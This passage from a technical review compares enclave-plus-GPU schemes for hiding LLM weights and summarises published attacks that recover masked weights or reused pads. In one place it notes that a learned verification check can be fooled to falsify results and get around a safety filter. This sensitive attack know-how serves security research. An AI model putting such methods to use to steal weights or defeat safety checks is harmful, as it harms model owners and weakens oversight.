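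The paper is also unclear about how much arithmetic the enclave did. Its list of components puts the query, key and value matrices and the feed-forward matrices inside the enclave. In a standard LLaMA-2 layer of that width, these matrices hold about 92% of the weights, so offloading the other 8% could speed up the enclave by at most 1.1 times. But the energy measurements list the feed-forward matrices as GPU work, and that division fits a speedup of 4.7 times better.

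The researchers timed transfers separately and measured 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds to move a tensor (one block of activations) from the GPU to the CPU. Four layers contain 28 linear layers, so if each returned one tensor, these copies would account for 6 to 8 of the 61 milliseconds that SecureInfer added per token. In a full 32-layer model, they would take 45 to 67 milliseconds. The measured time in the reverse direction was less than 0.01 milliseconds, which is implausibly short for a whole tensor. Even in 16-bit format, 300 tokens of width 4,096 occupy 2.5 MB, and sending them that fast would require about eight times the bandwidth of the card's link. The timer probably recorded only the start of the copy.

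Measurements with four layers may also be a poor guide to results with 32, since SecureInfer used 4.6 times as much energy per token as the GPU alone with one layer but only 1.8 times as much with four.

### Amulet: few crossings and more work for the GPU

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the repeated crossings. The enclave disguises the weights once, masks each input, and removes the mask from the final result. The GPU runs everything in between. Each pass therefore requires two visits to the enclave, or at most four crossings, regardless of the model's depth.

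For a linear layer, the enclave multiplies the input X on both sides by secret random matrices, giving PXQ, and the GPU holds the weights in the form Q⁻¹WS. The product is

PXQ · Q⁻¹WS = PXWS,

so Q cancels, and the true output XW stays hidden between P and S. For the first layer, the enclave also subtracts a fresh random matrix from X.

Such masks cannot be removed directly after a non-linear function has been applied. Amulet therefore expands each masked input into larger matrices, in which the GPU can apply the function to shuffled values without learning their positions. It then compresses the result. For the activation function ReLU, this takes four extra matrix multiplications and two Kronecker products, each of which builds a large matrix from all the pairwise products of the entries of two smaller ones. Linear layers need no extra multiplications.

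Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with a Core i7-10870H, an older version of SGX and an RTX 2070 Super with 8 GB of memory. Four sizes of GPT-2, up to the 1.5-billion-weight XL version, each took about 2.9 times as long as on the unprotected GPU, and the full set of twelve models took between 2.8 and 4.8 times as long. Amulet was 1.5 to 3 times faster than TSQP and TEESlice on the same laptop.

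Amulet nearly triples the running time, although by the three counts it should be among the fastest designs. It makes only a handful of crossings, moves little data and does almost no enclave arithmetic during a pass, but it adds work on the GPU, which none of the three counts includes. Its speed advantage over sending non-linear steps to the enclave also shrinks as the inputs grow.

The transformers were too large for the laptop's enclave, so the often-quoted speedup of eight to nine times over full enclave execution comes only from the image networks and does not apply to language models. Together with the slowdown figures, this speedup implies that the enclave was roughly 22 to 43 times slower than the GPU, consistent with the usual assumption of 30.

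The 2.9-fold slowdown also excludes preparation time. Disguising GPT-2-small took 4.5 seconds the first time, and making fresh masks for each further pass took 0.72 seconds. A laptop can build up a stock of masks while idle, but one that runs the model continuously could manage only about 1.4 passes per second, however fast its GPU was. Mao and colleagues timed GPT-2 on labeling film-review sentences, which takes a single pass, so their timings do not cover a conversation, where every new token needs another pass.

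### What a fair benchmark would report

Work on fully protected models gives a better example of how to report performance. *EnclaveX* (2026) tests a protected server with an NVIDIA H200 and reports time to first token, time between tokens and tokens per second at several batch sizes, with 500 requests for each prompt in the batch. Across these settings, confidential computing reduced throughput by 35% to 63% and increased time between tokens by 35% to 74%. Chrapek and colleagues put the overhead of an H100's protected mode at 4% to 8%, and found that it fell as batches grew. These tests of similar hardware differ so much that a single overhead figure is of little use without a description of the workload.

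For split designs, a useful benchmark would run a complete language model with a KV cache and report at least the following:

- **Both phases.** Time to first token and time between tokens, for short and long prompts and for one or several users.
- **All the baselines.** The unprotected GPU, the same CPU without an enclave, and the whole model in an enclave that uses every core and matrix unit. Many speedups shrink when the enclave baseline improves.
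- **The machine.** The type of enclave, its protected memory, the number of threads, and confirmation that the hardware protection was switched on, along with the measured price of a crossing and the copying speed.
- **Preparation.** The time and storage that masks take per token, and the speed the system can sustain once its stock runs out. Saini and colleagues found that fresh pads made TransLinkGuard 37 to 55 times slower than mixed ones, so two timings of the same design can differ by more than two designs do.
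- **Where the time goes.** Separate figures for the GPU, the enclave's arithmetic, copying and crossings, which would let readers estimate the delay on a different machine.

The largest gap in the evidence is that Li, Luo and colleagues published no running times for CoreGuard or ShadowNet, although the argument for CoreGuard depends on its speed. CoreGuard's counts imply that transfers take under a millisecond per later token even on the Raspberry Pi, compared with about 46 milliseconds for ShadowNet.

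## Whether masked weights stay secret, and what stronger masking costs

Masking slows the model for every user in order to keep its weights secret, so the owner gains nothing from the delay if a thief can undo the masks. In a test on Llama-3-8B, Saini and colleagues used the masked weights to rebuild a copy that scored 82.34% on school mathematics problems, the same as the original. The copy generated 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected original, because it no longer needed the enclave. Doing little of the computation in the enclave, or making few transfers between the enclave and the GPU, is therefore an advantage only if nobody can recover the weights placed on the GPU.

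Most published attacks compare the masked weights with the public model that the owner fine-tuned. The attack by Saini and colleagues needs no public model, but it works only against enclaves that reuse their pads.

### Why two tests of ShadowNet disagree

Li, Luo and colleagues found that copies stolen from models protected by ShadowNet reached 1.09 times the black-box accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues had earlier recovered 95% of the weights that ShadowNet hides. Across three image networks, their copies averaged 4.28 times the black-box accuracy, the same as copies of unprotected models. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the copy reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 81.6% without protection and 15.4% at the black-box level. ShadowNet clearly reduced the copy's accuracy only for AlexNet on two of the four datasets. The larger reduction was on STL10, where the copy reached 36% instead of 77%.

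The attacker in the CoreGuard paper apparently fine-tuned the masked weights directly, while Zhang and colleagues first used a public model to undo the masking.

Zhou and colleagues ran both attacks on the same four models. They masked the models with five published schemes, not including ShadowNet, and with the combination of all four building blocks. They gave the attacker up to 1% of the training data. The results below are averages over ten pairs of model and task.

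| What the thief starts from | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Masked weights, fine-tuned as they are | 40–41% |
| Public model, ignoring the masked weights | 62.5% |
| Masked weights, after comparison with the public model | 90–91% |
| Unprotected weights | 91.1% |

A thief who fine-tuned the masked weights directly did no better than guessing, which would score about 40% on this mix of tasks. But the masked weights were almost as useful as the originals to a thief who first compared them with the public model.

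The ShadowNet results are therefore compatible. For a fine-tuned public model, the 95% result is the better evidence, though it comes from image networks much smaller than Llama-3-8B. Neither test covers a model trained from scratch with no related public model.

### Attacks that use a public model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so each column of a fine-tuned matrix still points in nearly the same direction as the public column it came from. Wang, Dong and colleagues' *ArrowMatch* (2025) uses this similarity to attack five published schemes that leave those directions unchanged. The attack needs the public original model and a small set of the protected model's answers. Their defense, ArrowCloak, reduced ArrowMatch's effectiveness to near the black-box level in their tests.

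In August 2026, about a year after ArrowCloak was introduced, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) described an attack on it that needs only the masked weights and the exact public checkpoint (the saved weights from which fine-tuning started). The thief needs no training data and sends no queries to the protected model. ArrowCloak adds one secret vector to every column of a matrix, and a thief can find that vector by analyzing the columns together.

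The researchers tried the attack on six pairs of model and task and recovered between 99.92% and 100% of the hidden column order. Copies of three text or image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of the test inputs, and their accuracy differed from the originals' by at most 1.6 percentage points. Copies of two image generators drew the same main subject as the originals, but accessories, backgrounds and outlines differed.

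The attack on BERT took 11.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues tested no model as large as Llama-3-8B, but they derive that the attack time grows no faster than the cube of a matrix's width. By that rule, attacking Llama-3-8B would take at most a few hours on similar hardware.

The thief needs the public model that the secret model started from. When Liu and colleagues gave the attack a version of GPT-2 with the same architecture that someone else had trained separately, it recovered 0.09% of the order, and the resulting copy scored 51.8% on a task with two possible answers. But a thief can find the right model by searching through public checkpoints whose matrices have the right sizes. The measure Liu and colleagues use to rank candidates was 0.80 for the true starting point and 0.009 for the other model.

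In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, an attack that works against more of the schemes. The attacker has the public original model, labelled examples equal to at most 1% of the training set, and several differently masked versions of the same weights. They only observe the protocol running as designed.

| Scheme | Accuracy of the copy made with Collapse |
|---|---|
| LoRO | 90.6% |
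| TransLinkGuard | 90.6% |
| TSQP | 90.5% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.3% |
| All four building blocks combined | 90.0% |
| No protection | 91.1% |
| Black-box level | 62.5% |

These are averages over the same ten pairs, each from a single run. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights and all the tasks were classification, so the test does not show how well a stolen chatbot would write. Zhou and colleagues also tested each scheme's weight transformation without the rest of its protocol. Even so, the schemes are about one point from no protection and 28 points from the black-box level, and variation between runs is unlikely to explain that difference.

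### The security argument for ArrowCloak

Wang, Dong and colleagues had supported ArrowCloak with tests and with a cryptographic argument that relates recovering the weights to Learning With Errors, a problem that CoreGuard's designers also cite. To show that a scheme is as hard to break as Learning With Errors is to solve, a designer has to show that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve Learning With Errors. According to Liu and colleagues, the ArrowCloak argument goes in the opposite direction by rewriting the thief's task to resemble Learning With Errors, which does not rule out an easier way to recover the weights.

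They also found a scaling error in how the argument converts fractions to whole numbers. The argument also wrongly treats the changes made by fine-tuning as independent random noise. Liu and colleagues checked whether these changes at least follow the bell curve that the argument assumes. The changes did in all 73 of BERT's protected matrices, but in only one of 48 in an image classifier and in none of the 128 in each of the two image generators. Following the bell curve did not protect BERT, because the attack still recovered its hidden order completely.

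### Changing the masks more often, or making them thicker

Zhou and colleagues conclude that replacing the masks from time to time, as LoRO and ArrowCloak do, can make the weights easier to steal. Each replacement gives the thief another masked version of the same weights, and the Collapse attack combines at least four versions to remove a low-rank mask. Keeping the same masks would prevent this, but ArrowCloak would still be vulnerable to the attack by Liu and colleagues, which needs only one version.

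The other obvious remedy is to build the mask from many secret vectors. Liu and colleagues tried this on a BERT model that decides whether film reviews are positive. The last column of the table gives the arithmetic needed to remove the mask, as a share of the arithmetic the enclave would do if it handled all the protected matrices itself.

| Secret vectors per matrix | Hidden order recovered | Copy agrees with the original | Enclave arithmetic |
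|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ArrowCloak as published) | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

Agreement of 48% on a task with two answers is no better than chance, so masking with 512 vectors did protect the model. But the enclave then does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU, so the split has no purpose. With 256 vectors the enclave does half the work, and the copy still agrees with the original three times out of four. The attacker in this test had no labelled data. An attacker who could fine-tune the copy would probably do better, so the table may overstate how much protection masks with more vectors give.

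### The price of fresh pads

The padded designs can use fresh pads or pads mixed from a small stored set. When Saini and colleagues timed TransLinkGuard on Llama-3-8B in February 2026, the first token took 187 seconds with fresh pads and 3.61 seconds with mixed ones. For each layer, fresh pads needed over 70 milliseconds of enclave arithmetic per token and 224 MB of memory, while mixed pads needed 0.23 milliseconds and 0.7 MB.

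Their enclave code ran on a single thread, so fresh pads could be faster than they measured. If the pad arithmetic spread perfectly over all sixteen cores of the server's two processors, the first token would still take about 15 seconds. The pads for a 128-token prompt need about 480 billion operations, which would take seven seconds at the speed that Chrapek and colleagues' enclaves reached with many cores and matrix units. The seven-second estimate is probably optimistic, because those units work on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers and the pads need 31-bit arithmetic.

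A faster enclave shortens the wait for pads, but preparing them still takes the same share of the operations needed to run the whole model. For TransLinkGuard that share is 24%, so a device in constant use can run at most about four times as fast as it would with everything in the enclave. For ShadowNet the share is 93%, so preparing fresh pads cancels nearly all of the speedup. For CoreGuard it is 0.8%, and the limit is above one hundred times.

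The delay from fresh pads grows in proportion to model size. For Llama-3.1 with 405 billion weights, Saini and colleagues put it at almost one second per layer and up to 32 seconds per token. The per-token figure fits a model with 32 layers, but Llama-3.1-405B has 126, so the delay would be about two minutes per token.

### What reusing pads gives away

Pads mixed from a small stored set look random one at a time, but they are all combinations of the same few vectors. After enough observations, a thief can tell the pads apart from the data they are supposed to hide. Saini and colleagues assume that the thief controls the machine, knows the protocol, and can send the enclave activations of his choosing. He needs no public model or training data, and the enclave itself works as designed. Under these conditions, Saini and colleagues recovered the secret orders of a TransLinkGuard-style model,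 and with them the exact weights.

They ran the attack on a simulation of the protocol and used the real SGX server only for the timings above. One layer of Llama-3-8B took 6.2 minutes with single-threaded code, so all 32 would take a little over three hours. One layer of the 405-billion-weight model took 101 minutes, so the whole model would take about nine days with the same code.

The attack always failed until the attacker had seen as many samples as there were stored pads, and after that it always worked. Mixing each pad from a random subset of the stored ones only increased the number of samples needed. Storing more pads lengthened the attack in proportion, but an enclave with 128 MB of memory can hold at most about 56 per layer for Llama-3-8B. The enclave also cannot easily reject suspicious activations, because the GPU runs the non-linear steps in TransLinkGuard and the known ways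 of checking a GPU's work cover only linear layers.

The same shortcut undermines SOTER's protection against false results, because SOTER builds its hidden test inputs from a few stored vectors. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can learn to recognise these inputs just by watching the traffic, then answer them correctly and falsify the other results, for instance to get around a safety filter. TSQP uses the same check. This attack was also simulated, using activations drawn from a normal distribution rather than from a running model.

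Slalom's check does not have this weakness, because it sends the GPU no test inputs that an attacker could learn to recognise.

### A proposed repair and newer designs

Collapse and ArrowMatch both depend on each masked column still resembling one original column. Zhou and colleagues propose to remove that resemblance by making each column on the GPU a blend of two original columns, and by blending the rows in the same way. The enclave blends the input to match and separates the outputs afterwards. Because each blend involves only two columns, the enclave's work still grows with the number of activations, not the number of weights.

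Against Collapse, the blended scheme held the copy to an average of 62.2% over nine model-task pairs, equal to the black-box level, compared with 89.7% for the strongest earlier scheme. One BERT layer took 903 ms in the prototype, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923 ms. Preparing the data for the GPU took 139 ms, twice ArrowCloak's 67 ms, but this was a small part of the total.

Zhou and colleagues say they do not claim the repair is secure in general. They tested it only against Collapse, with the settings they had used for the older schemes, and did not build an attack aimed at the blending. Results also varied widely between tasks. On one task the copy reached only 0.78 times the black-box level, so the thief would have done better to ignore the masked weights. On another, with the smaller Qwen2.5 model, it reached 1.31 times. ArrowCloak had also reduced the best attack of its time to about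 the black-box level, but that result did not hold against a new attack.

*SLIP* (2024) aims for security that does not depend on which attacks exist. It splits each weight matrix into two parts. The secure machine keeps the more sensitive part, and the untrusted machine does most of the computing with the other. SLIP's designers describe it as provably secure, with no loss of accuracy and little added delay. According to Saini and colleagues, it pads the activations and subtracts a precomputed correction, as ShadowNet and TransLinkGuard do. The model's owner therefore also has to choose between preparing fresh pads and reusing old ones.

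*MOSAIC*, a July 2026 design by Chiang, Zingg and colleagues, masks the multiplications that the GPU performs. According to zkSecurity, it runs models with 70 billion weights at close to the accuracy of ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and its security rests on Learning With Errors and a related problem. A reader of zkSecurity's description objected that one coding benchmark would not reveal small errors that build up over long answers. Chiang and colleagues also found a flaw in ArrowCloak's Learning With Errors argument, independently of Liu and colleagues, but did not try to recover any weights.

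### Whether CoreGuard is affected

None of these studies tested an attack on CoreGuard. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss it, and Saini and colleagues attacked SOTER and a TransLinkGuard-style protocol. Liu and colleagues list CoreGuard among the schemes that ArrowMatch can break, but they cite this as known and did not test it. Any conclusion about CoreGuard from these studies is therefore an inference, and it depends on the model and the pads.

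If a model was fine-tuned from a public one, the attack in Collapse would very likely work on CoreGuard too. CoreGuard locks weights only by reordering rows and columns, as TransLinkGuard does, and Collapse stole nearly the full value of weights locked this way. CoreGuard should be easier to attack than TransLinkGuard because it uses the same order for every locked layer, and its unlocked first half would help a thief identify the public original.

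CoreGuard is designed for a different case, in which a company wants to protect the general ability of a base model it trained itself. If the company has published no similar model, attacks that compare weights have no model to compare against, as the failed test with the wrong GPT-2 illustrates. The main evidence then comes from CoreGuard's own tests, in which the thief fine-tuned the locked weights or trained a substitute for the enclave's step. CoreGuard also offers an argument based on Learning With Errors, but it appears to run in the same wrong direction as ArrowCloak's.

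The attack on reused pads should also work against CoreGuard, because its enclave exchanges the same padded and shuffled activations with the GPU as TransLinkGuard's. It would take less time, because the thief has to break only one authorisation instead of one in every layer. Fresh pads prevent the attack and are practical for CoreGuard, since they would add about six seconds to a 128-token prompt even with Saini and colleagues' single-threaded code. A device that runs out of prepared pads has to accept that delay, because reusing a stored set would expose the shuffling order that unlocks half of the model.
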